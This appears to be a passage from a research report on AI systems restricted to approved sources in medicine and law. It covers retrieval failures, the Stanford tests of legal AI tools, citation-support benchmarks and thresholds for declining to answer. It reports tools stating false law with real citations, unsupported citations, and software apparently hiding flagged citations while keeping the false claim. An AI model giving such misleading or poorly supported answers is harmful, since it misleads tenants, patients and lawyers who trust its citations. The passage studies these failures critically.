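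No body has the same power to settle a medical disagreement. Patient.info's advice on taking ibuprofen with amlodipine, for instance, is less cautious than Healthify's. The two sites largely agree about the drug but differ on how much caution to advise for a reader they don't know. A curator could rank one site above the other, prefer the newer page, or have the system decline to answer. The most useful reply would probably give both positions and explain the difference, since both suggest a brief talk with a pharmacist.

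*CLEAR* (2026) describes a method for handling disagreement between sources. The system decides whether to keep its first conclusion, revise it or look for more evidence, taking into account which sources support which answer.

Models may do worse when left to resolve conflicts between sources on their own, though the evidence is thin. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, had five small open models use research abstracts to answer six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, then compared the answers with official Australian leaflets. When they replaced the most relevant abstracts with the most contradictory ones, the answers' word overlap with the leaflets fell by 4% to 20%, depending on the model.

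Much of that drop came from losing the most relevant abstracts. The models did worse even with the least contradictory abstracts, and the gap between the least and most contradictory sets was only about 2% to 6%. Word overlap is a crude measure, because an answer can share most of its words with a leaflet and still get the dose wrong.

### Withdrawn and superseded text

Journals retract papers that prove fraudulent or badly flawed, and a medical collection should stop using them at once. Many AI tools failed to do so in mid-2025. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. They asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling 8 of the 15 papers correctly across all the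 questions. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, three tools built for research, handled none correctly.

Labenbacher and colleagues report in a preprint that OpenEvidence did well on topic overviews but recognised retractions for only 2 of the 13 papers it covered. They suggest that the specialised tools may hold static copies of the literature and seldom check them against retraction notices. If so, a restricted collection can become outdated in a way that a live search would not, unless someone keeps updating it.

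Law needs the opposite treatment, because old statutes still govern old events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version that applies usually depends on when the relevant events took place, although some new provisions also apply to earlier events. For example, when England abolished section 21 evictions, transitional rules let some landlords who had served a section 21 notice before 1 May 2026 continue their cases. A tenant fighting one of those cases needs the old law. If a curator had deleted it, the system would have no answer for her or would give her the wrong rule.

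Models err by applying rules that a legislature has replaced and by applying the newest rule to events that an older one governs. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built 312 expert-checked questions on German statutes to test for both errors. They conclude that a system must treat dates as a hard constraint by working out when the events happened and excluding every version of the statute that was not in force then.

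### Right in general, wrong for this patient

A source can be current, accurate and highly ranked but still not fit the person asking. A guideline for adults may be wrong for a child, and a list of likely causes of a symptom written in Boston may be wrong in Nairobi.

Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence in *Promise or Precaution*. Eleven clinicians in six countries entered standard cases in June and July 2025, giving their hospital and country each time. They rated 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. But none of the references came from the Global South, and the tool did not mention malaria for a feverish child in Kenya. It also did not cite the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines for a heart case in Canada.

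The study was small and the researchers rated the answers themselves, so the percentages are rough. But recognizing the malaria omission doesn't require fine judgement. A citation check would have missed it, because every reference could be real and every sentence faithful to its source despite the omission.

One remedy is to record whom each document applies to. The 40,000-document collection described earlier stores the target population, region and version alongside each passage that supports a medical claim. A system could compare those fields with what the user has said and ask the user for any missing details. In law, the equivalent fields are the jurisdiction, the court and the dates in force.

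### Questions that the sources do not reach

How well a corpus covers users' questions depends on what they ask, because journals and drug leaflets contain answers to different questions. The size of a collection therefore reveals little about its coverage. In the study by Javadi and colleagues, the search found no research abstract for 402 of the 1,476 medicines.

Trials need many patients, so the best evidence on a disease that affects a few hundred people may be a set of case reports, which EvidenceGrade would mark D. A strict quality threshold therefore most disadvantages patients with rare diseases, whose own doctors are the least likely to know the answer.

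Small jurisdictions produce few appeals, so many points of law there have no binding decision. On those points, lawyers rely on persuasive authority from elsewhere. A system that accepts only binding sources would have to decline to answer questions about them. If it also accepts persuasive sources, it has to tell the user that the local court might decide otherwise.

Restricting a system to authoritative sources leaves a gap for speakers of minority languages. OpenEvidence claims to accept questions in any language, but most of the references in the answers that Martyniuk and McNeil examined were American. If a system translates an English guideline into Somali, the organisation that issued the guideline has not checked the translation.

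Guideline panels never consider many everyday questions. Someone flying from London to Tokyo may want to know how to adjust the timing of a daily tablet. A tenant may want to know how firmly to word a letter about a broken boiler. A sensible pharmacist or housing adviser could help, largely from experience that isn't written down in any approved source.

Access can also depend on the user's country. OpenEvidence blocked users in the European Union and the United Kingdom on 27 April 2026, citing uncertainty over EU rules on AI, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*.

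### When the official source is wrong

Official sources can be late or mistaken, and politicians can change them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", contradicting a long-standing scientific conclusion. More than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people have found no link between the two, according to a statement quoted by Pharmacy Times.

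A system that treated the CDC as an approved source could have given parents a false answer grounded in that source. A general-purpose model might have done better, because its training text contained decades of research supporting the opposite conclusion. Restricting sources concentrates the risk, because one edit to one page can change the answer for every user.

People can still check and correct a known source. An archive kept the CDC's earlier page, so anyone could compare the two versions. A developer who noticed the change could have removed the page from the system's sources that day, but a false claim that a model learned in training is hard to find and delete.

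Correction can be slow, though. In May 2026 a toxicology journal retracted a 2010 study that linked hepatitis B vaccination of newborn boys to autism. An independent review had found fundamental flaws, including a sample with only 31 cases of autism, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Study linking autism and vaccines retracted*. By then the study had featured in a CDC review, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism*. The CDC later revised its autism page but still cited a recently retracted study there, according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

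A developer that removes the CDC from its approved sources must also decide whom to trust instead. John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts, relied on the agency for 30 years but now calls it "completely unreputable" (Brown, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, 2026). Some paediatricians have begun writing their own guidance. A developer could approve that guidance, keep the CDC's page, or show both and explain the conflict. Users can challenge the choice only if the developer publishes its list of sources and the date of each change.

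## How a system is confined to its sources, and where this fails

A model given a set of approved sources can still answer from what it learned in training, so other software has to find the right passages, give them to the model and check what it writes. Most systems do this with some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Any of these steps can fail, even when the approved sources contain the right answer.

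Suppose a private tenant in Leeds types "My landlord gave me 14 days' notice. Must I leave?" and doesn't say where she lives. The system's source collection contains the English eviction guidance, a page on lodgers, the New York courts' guidance and some judgments from both jurisdictions.

### From the collection to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the documents into short passages, because a model works better from a few relevant paragraphs than from the full set of documents. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers cancer questions from medical guidelines. Its passages are 512 tokens long (a few hundred words), and neighbouring passages share 100 tokens so that fewer sentences lose their context.

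Splitting a document into passages can separate a rule from its exception. One passage might say that a landlord needs a court order to evict someone, and the next that this does not apply to lodgers. A passage can also lose the heading that gave its country or date, unless the developer stores those details with it.

The software then searches for passages that fit the question. *Keyword search*, of which BM25 is a common version, finds passages that share words with the question and gives more weight to rare words. *Vector search* compares meanings. A model turns the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

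Each method can go wrong on the tenant's question. A keyword search for "14 days' notice" would favour New York's 14-day rent demand and could miss an English page that says "two weeks". A vector search would connect "14 days" with "two weeks", but it could return eviction pages from the wrong country because they are similar in meaning.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered a real but obscure order by a different judge, in a case brought by William Luther. The order used the word "judge" nine times, which probably made it a closer match for the question.

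Neither keyword search nor vector search is reliably better. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared them on questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. When GPT-5 wrote the answers, 20% contained an unsupported claim after keyword search and 36% after vector search. With GPT-4, the figures were 31% after keyword search and 20% after vector search. Many products run both searches and merge the results.

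A slower model, the *reranker*, may then read each candidate passage alongside the question and put the best matches first. It may still rank a 2025 guide to section 21 evictions high for the tenant in Leeds.

Filters on place and date deal with this better, because ordinary software can apply them without any judgement by the model. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) used such a filter in *NitiBench+*, a test of models on Thai law. Their collection holds every dated version of each section of Thai statute, and the software removes versions not in force on the day of the court's decision. The filter is needed because half of the 156,650 Thai court decisions they checked cite law that a later act has amended or repealed.

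A filter can miss outdated law in a source that is otherwise still valid. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI which legal test applies to abortion restrictions. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but took its answer from that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Similarly, an English judgment from 2025 may still be good law on one point but contain an outdated description of section 21.

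Search software returns the closest passages it has, even if none of them answers the question. A source-restricted system therefore needs a separate check on whether the passages are enough to answer it, and models vary in how well they judge this. For the tenant in Leeds, the passages are not enough, because the answer depends on where she lives and whether she is a lodger, so the system should ask her. If it skips the check, it will give her the law of whichever place the top passage came from.

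Suppose she replies that she rents a flat in England from a private landlord who lives elsewhere. The software searches again, then puts the best passages into the model's prompt with an instruction to answer only from them. Two kinds of error are common here.

The model may misread an accurate passage. The English rules list some grounds on which two weeks' notice is enough, and a model could turn that into a rule for every tenant. Westlaw's tool misread a passage when it wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. The passage only described what the defendant, the company that ran the game, had announced.

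The model may also add material from its training, such as the two months' notice that section 21 used to require. Magesh and colleagues warn of this risk whenever a special rule in the retrieved text conflicts with a general rule that is common in the training data.

Some systems check an answer claim by claim after the model has written it. Vladika and colleagues built one that splits the answer into single facts, searches the guidelines again for each fact, and has a model mark it true or false. The system rewrites the false facts, checks them again up to three times, and then rewrites the whole answer.

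Doctors and a medically trained scientist found that this check caught only about half of the false statements (46% to 52%) on three sets of questions that the team had not used to tune it. When it marked a statement false, it was right at least 85% of the time. On real cancer cases, the most difficult set, it improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. The checking model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and a newer model may do better.

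The designers of such a check also have to choose between missing more errors and raising more false alarms. When Vladika and colleagues gave the checking model four worked examples instead of none, the share of errors it caught rose from 44% to 78%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 61%. They accepted the false alarms because a later step could dismiss them.

A badly designed check can hide errors. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and suppressed those that Westlaw's citator, KeyCite, had flagged as bad law. If so, the software left the false statement in place but removed the citation that could have alerted readers to the error.

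The last step is declining to answer. A system can decline because the search found nothing close to the question, the passages don't settle it, or a claim failed the check. If only one claim failed, the system can leave it out and give a partial answer.

A poor search can cause a false abstention. If the software fails to find the English guidance, the system will report that its sources do not answer the question. The tenant cannot tell this failure from a real gap in the collection.

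### How tightly a system can be confined

Developers use the words "answers only from trusted sources" for quite different designs. From loosest to tightest, they include:

1. **Instruction.** The prompt tells the model to rely on approved sources, and the model may have a search tool. Nothing forces it to use either.
2. **Compulsory retrieval.** The software searches the collection for every question and puts the passages in the prompt. The model can still misread them or add to them.
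3. **Checking.** Software or a second model compares each claim with the passages and removes what they do not support.
4. **Quotation only.** The model chooses passages, and the software copies them word for word.

An instruction alone is a weak way to confine a system to its sources. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models a tool that searched Thai law, and four of them never used it. One of the four, which was trained specially for Thai law, invented 19% of the statute sections it cited.

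A quotation-only system cannot make up a statute, but it can pick the wrong sentence, as in the earlier ibuprofen example. It also cannot combine passages. The tenant needs the length of notice from one page and the rule about courts from another, and she would have to connect them herself. Nor can the system translate a difficult paragraph or explain it in plain words. A lay user would go to a chatbot instead of the official guide mainly for these kinds of help.

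One compromise lets the model explain the law in its own words but requires it to quote its sources exactly for each point. Software can compare a quotation with its source letter by letter, so false quotations should be among the easiest errors to prevent, but they still occur. In April 2026 a US federal appeals court dealt with a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments.

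Casetext, the original maker of CoCounsel, advertised in 2023 that it had set the tool to answer from known, reliable sources "or not to answer at all". This is a fair description of source-restricted answering, but users had no way to see which of the four designs the tool used.

### An official chatbot that got the law wrong

A system that draws on reputable sources can still give wrong answers, as New York City's MyCity chatbot did. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners, saying it drew on more than 2,000 of the city's own business web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup, a news site, asked it about ordinary rules. It incorrectly answered that in New York landlords could lock tenants out or refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash.

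The errors recurred. Ten members of The Markup's staff each asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, and all ten were told no. The city's own human rights commission enforces the rule requiring landlords to accept them.

Outsiders could not tell which step had failed. The search may have missed the right page, the pages may not have covered the rule, or the model may have answered from memory. In each case the system should have declined to answer. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings that its answers were not legal advice. In early 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

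The city's seal on the page made the answers more believable than those of a general-purpose chatbot. The people most at risk were those who did not use the city's chatbot. For example, a landlord who believed its answers could have locked out a tenant.

### What a citation can show

Most of these systems attach citations so that readers can check the answers. A citation can have three separate properties:

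- The source exists.
- The source supports the claim.
- The claim is true.

A chatbot can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim, and whether the source supports the claim is separate from whether the claim is true. A chatbot might tell a tenant in Leeds to be out by day 14 and link to real government guidance that doesn't support this. The source might support a claim that is no longer true, as with a 2025 guide to section 21. Or the chatbot might correctly tell the tenant that her landlord needs a court order, but link to a page about deposits. She can't confirm the claim from that page and may wrongly conclude that the chatbot made it up.

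*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the user's situation and what they intend to do. It notes that a list of links often shows only that the sources exist, and leaves the rest of the checking to people who may lack the time, background knowledge or journal access to do it.

Advertising has relied on the difference between a citation that exists and one that supports the answer. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". After the criticism described below, the company explained in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it was promising only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations, not perfection. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet this standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*,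 the school desegregation case.

The main test of whether cited sources support AI medical answers is SourceCheckup. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 common medical questions and requested sources. Their software split each response into statements, fetched the cited pages, and had a model judge whether any of them supported each statement. This produced about 58,000 statement-source pairs.

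Between 50% and 90% of the responses, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. Web search helped, but when GPT-4o could search, its sources still did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

A model did the judging, so its errors could affect the results. In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time, which is good enough to trust the broad result but not small differences between models. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. SourceCheckup measures whether sources support a statement, not whether the statement is true, so many of the unsupported statements may have been correct. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, the research team's account for general readers,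 explains that support still matters because doctors and patients use references to verify what a model tells them.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale, ran the best-known test of source-restricted products in spring 2024. They tested Lexis+ AI, which searched LexisNexis's whole legal collection; Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which searched Westlaw's cases and statutes; and Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only the practical guides that Thomson Reuters's own lawyers write. All three have since changed or been replaced, so the results are out of date, but they remain useful because the team examined in detail how the tools failed.

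The team wrote or collected 202 questions and *preregistered* them, that is, filed them before testing so that they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as a recent change in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

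People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An answer was *accurate* if it was correct and cited valid sources for its key claims. It was *incomplete* if the tool refused, gave an irrelevant reply, or was correct but cited nothing. It was *hallucinated* if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support the claim or did not apply, so a correct statement with a citation from the wrong jurisdiction counted as a hallucination. An additional grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

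| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working from memory. But declining often does not make a system's remaining answers safe. Ask Practical Law AI declined often because its collection is small, yet about 46% of its answers were hallucinated, excluding incomplete ones, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. With so many wrong answers, it should have declined more or searched better.

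The tools failed at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI. The documents Westlaw retrieved often seemed relevant, but reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to make a mistake.

Many of the errors would have been hard to spot. Lexis+ AI gave the team an answer that wrongly described sleeping on state-owned land without permission as a crime in Missouri. The answer cited a real case, but in that case the state's highest court had struck the law down. Westlaw generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. A lawyer would recognize the Nebraska error immediately, but would have to read the Missouri case to find the other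 one.

The tools handled false premises better than the team had feared. When asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can, and cited cases. This matters for lay users, who are more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law.

### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters first objected that the team had tested the wrong product. The version of the study published in May 2024 included only one of its products, Ask Practical Law AI, which the company said was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext, a legal technology news site, agreed that the comparison with Lexis+ AI was unfair, but also reported that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the team added the Westlaw tool to the study. The Westlaw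 tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, also objected in a post for Thomson Reuters that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He said the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests on real research questions. His objection is fair with respect to the error rates, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say that their figures do not estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. But the company did not publish its questions or its grading, so outsiders could not check the 90% figure.

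LexisNexis objected to the team's definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the definition was broader than the company's, and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), the Westlaw executive also preferred "errors", because many people take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication.

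A narrower definition that covers only fabrication would lower the figures without making the tools safer. A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for it, but that search would not reveal the Missouri error, which the narrower definition would count as a success.

Pfeifer also said that a version of Lexis+ AI released in late April 2024, just after the tests, fixed many of the problems. That may be true, but the tests did not cover that version. LexisNexis released a successor, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released its current CoCounsel in August 2025.

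### What newer tests add

In a study that appeared in August 2026, Das and colleagues tested eight systems whose workings they could inspect. They paired each of the two search methods with four models and asked 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. They split every answer into claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted even one claim or failed to support it.

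The share of answers with at least one bad claim ranged from 8% to 48%. It was lowest for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code and highest for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with vector search on the GDPR. Most of the affected answers contained only one bad claim.

Longer answers are more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim, even when each claim is very likely to be right. On the GDPR, keyword search with GPT-5 produced about 18 claims per answer, and only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸), and the actual figure was 20%. A system that gives the tenant three sentences is therefore much less likely to mislead her than one that gives her a page.

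The rates also depend heavily on the questions. When a legal expert wrote 71 new questions about the same civil code, the rate for keyword search with GPT-5 rose from 8% to 34%. False premises were one cause of trouble. For example, one question in the main set asked how the GDPR requires companies to file their assessments in a public register, but the GDPR has no such requirement. A tenant who asks "How many days do I have to move out after a 14-day notice?" makes the same kind of mistake. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

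*Agents*, models that plan their own searches and work through several steps, have more opportunities to go wrong. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents on 3,414 problems in Chinese law. A judging model checked each agent's full record, including its intermediate reasoning, for 27 types of error. The best agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89% of its attempts.

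That figure does not describe everyday use, because for questions with a fixed answer, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on every try. An error in the agent's working also may not reach the user. More worryingly, on average 68% of the agents' correct answers to those questions rested on reasoning with at least one error about the law, so an agent can give a lawyer the right conclusion with a bad argument for it.

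*NitiBench+*, by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, has the most current results, up to 13 November 2026, and shows that the old problem of models citing statute sections that don't exist has nearly gone. Citing from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The weakest model, a small open one from Nvidia, invented 53%. With a search tool, all the proprietary models invented none or almost none.

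Models that cite real law can still apply it wrongly. In one setting, the researchers gave each model the exact sections that the court had relied on, so the models didn't have to search for them. The proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, depending on the model.

Models can also apply the wrong version of a law. In one study, 13 open models received either the text in force when the court decided or the current text of the same sections. Where an amendment had changed the rule at issue, the models scored an average of 0.45 points lower on the Thai bar's ten-point scale with the current text, though they cited nearly the same sections with both versions.

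In one case from Thailand, a woman died leaving no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added them in 2015. A model that uses the current text wrongly answers that the sister gets the money. The section it cites exists and supports that answer, so a citation check would not find the error.

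## When declining is better than answering

Even a system that checks its sources and citations will give some wrong answers, so its developer has to decide how confident the system must be before it answers. Decision theory gives a rule for setting this threshold by comparing the harm a wrong answer would do with the harm of giving no answer.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and D the cost of declining. A right answer costs nothing. If the system answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs (1 − p)W on average. Declining costs D in every case. The system should therefore answer when

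(1 − p)W < D, or equivalently, p > 1 − D/W.

W and D can be in any unit, since only their ratio matters.

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice her landlord should have given her. A wrong answer could lead her to give up a home she had a right to stay in, so set its harm, W, at 10. If she is seeing a free housing adviser tomorrow, a refusal does her little harm, say D = 2, and the threshold is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If her notice runs out tomorrow and she can't reach an adviser, D might be 6, and the threshold falls to 0.4. No single threshold suits both cases. When the system is 70% sure, answering does an average harm of 3 in either case, which is worse than refusing the tenant who has an adviser (2) but better than refusing the one who doesn't (6).

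The threshold of 0.4 follows from setting D at 6, which means that leaving this tenant to guess alone is 60% as bad as misleading her. At that threshold, the system would give some answers that are more likely wrong than right. Anyone who finds this reckless probably thinks that D is lower or W is higher. The system can also reduce W by telling the tenant when an answer is uncertain, since she is then less likely to risk her home by relying on it.

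A system can use the same arithmetic to decide when to ask a clarifying question. Suppose a user asks about ibuprofen and "blood-pressure tablets", and the system is 60% sure of its answer but would be 95% sure if it knew the name of the tablets. With W = 10 and D = 2, the expected loss is 4 for answering at once and 2 for declining. If the user's time and trouble count as a loss of 0.5, asking and then answering has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1, the lowest of the three.

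### What a system would need to know

To vary its threshold, a system needs estimates of D, W and p for each user. D depends on whether the user can reach a pharmacist or adviser in time, and on what happens if they do nothing. W depends on whether the user could undo the mistake and whether anyone would catch it first. A wrong answer about ramipril usually does less harm when a doctor asks than when a patient does, because the doctor can check it against the leaflet. Refusing a doctor also does less harm, because she has other references.

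D and W often rise together. A patient with no doctor loses more from a refusal (higher D) but also has nobody to spot a bad answer (higher W). If D is 6, raising W from 10 to 20 raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7. A developer who lowers the threshold for isolated users without reconsidering W would give them too many wrong answers.

A system could ask, "Can you speak to a pharmacist today?" Some users would give whichever reply got them an answer, and the system cannot check whether the reply is true.

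A source-restricted system declines whenever its sources lack the answer, whatever p and D are, so it does not follow the threshold rule. Under that rule, a model that is 95% likely to be right about a fact missing from the collection should answer both tenants. The best defence of the stricter policy is that nobody can verify the 95%. A developer can inspect a passage in an approved source, but a model's tone is a weak guide to p. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge.

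### Chow and the reject option

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published it in 1957 in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Printing on a cheque can be smudged, and Chow worked out when a machine should reject a character instead of guessing. Chow assigned separate losses to a misreading (W), a rejection (D) and a correct reading (C). The machine should reject a character when the probability that its best guess is correct falls below (W − D)/(W − C), which becomes 1 − D/W when C is zero.

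Researchers now call this the *reject option*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the standard form, in which the penalty for rejecting is less than half the penalty for an error, so the threshold is always above 0.5. That assumption is reasonable for cheques, because a clerk can read the ones the machine rejects. It does not fit the tenant who can't reach an adviser, for whom D is 60% of W and the threshold is therefore 0.4. If she asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether she must leave, the system should never decline, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

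Later work relaxed some of Chow's assumptions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejecting vary from case to case, so the threshold varies too. Chow also assumed that the true probabilities are known, but in real systems they usually aren't, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, it will answer at an average cost of 3, when declining would have cost 2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case.

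*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model can't reliably identify the right answer, sometimes because the input lacks a necessary fact. For example, a user who mentions "just the tablets for my blood pressure" hasn't named the drug, so a clarifying question would help but more training data would not. In *novelty rejection*, the input is too unlike the model's training data. This could happen with a question about a drug approved last week, and more detail from the user would not fix it.

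### Answer rate and selective risk

Two figures describe how a system behaves at a given threshold. The *answer rate*, which statisticians call "coverage", is the share of questions the system answers. *Selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of them wrong has an answer rate of 60% and a selective risk of 5%.

Lowering the threshold raises the answer rate and usually the selective risk. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against answer rate. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) draw this curve in *Knowing When Not to Answer* by moving the threshold from 0 to 1 and recording both figures at each step.

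The table does this for ten invented questions, sorted from the most to the least confident answer. Each row shows what happens if the system answers that question and all those above it, and declines the rest. The last two columns add up the penalties over all ten questions, with W = 10.

| Confidence | This answer | Answer rate | Selective risk | Total cost if D = 2 | Total cost if D = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
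| 0.97 | Right | 10% | 0% | 18 | 54 |
| 0.94 | Right | 20% | 0% | 16 | 48 |
| 0.91 | Right | 30% | 0% | 14 | 42 |
| 0.86 | Right | 40% | 0% | **12** | 36 |
| 0.78 | Wrong | 50% | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| 0.74 | Right | 60% | 17% | 18 | 34 |
| 0.69 | Right | 70% | 14% | 16 | 28 |
| 0.58 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 24 | 32 |
| 0.45 | Right | 90% | 22% | 22 | **26** |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 30 | 30 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system answers four questions, all correctly, and declines six, three of which it would have answered correctly. This threshold gives the lowest total loss for people with D = 2. For people with D = 6, the best threshold is 0.4, at which the system answers nine questions and gets two wrong. Giving either group the other's threshold raises its total loss by 10.

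A stricter threshold can increase selective risk. In the table, risk rises from 14% to 20% when the system gives five answers instead of seven, because it drops two right answers and keeps the wrong one. The method depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones.

Real systems can fail to meet this requirement. Abdaljalil and colleagues built a system that breaks a scientific question into conditions and scores how well the evidence supports each one, and they tested it with six language models. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, declining to answer the least confident fifth of cases cut the error rate on the rest from about 60% to about 50%. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, the same step slightly raised the error rate for all six models. With Mistral Large, for example, it rose from 62.5% to 66.3%. The error rate on PubMedQA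 fell only when the system declined far more often.

### Setting a threshold from test data

A developer who can't put a figure on W and D can choose a limit on selective risk instead, such as 5%, and look for a threshold that meets it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in building the system.
2. Run the system on them, recording its confidence and whether each answer was right.
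3. For each candidate threshold, calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors among the answered questions.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which that upper limit stays below the target.

Suppose there are 1,000 test questions. At a threshold of 0.8, the system answers 600 and gets 24 wrong, a selective risk of 4%. This is below the 5% target, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 5.6%, so the true risk could exceed the target. At 0.9, the system answers 400 and gets 8 wrong, a selective risk of 2% with an upper limit of about 3.6%, so the developer should choose 0.9. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will meet the target by luck, so careful methods also correct for the number tried.

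Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used a procedure of this kind in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the model still answered for almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses.

*Conformal prediction* is a related family of methods. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to multiple-choice medical questions. They set aside 30% of the questions, recorded the probability the model gave the right option in each, and used these probabilities to calculate a cutoff. For a new question, the method keeps every option that passes the cutoff, and the resulting set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A set with one option indicates that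 the model is confident, and a larger set indicates that it is unsure.

This guarantee does not limit selective risk. Suppose the sets for 900 of 1,000 questions contain the right answer, as guaranteed. If a system answers only when the set has a single option, and that happens 400 times, all 100 sets that lack the right answer could be among those 400, giving a selective risk of 25%. Some newer conformal methods limit the error rate directly, but they rely on the same assumption about the questions.

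### How much a clean test can show

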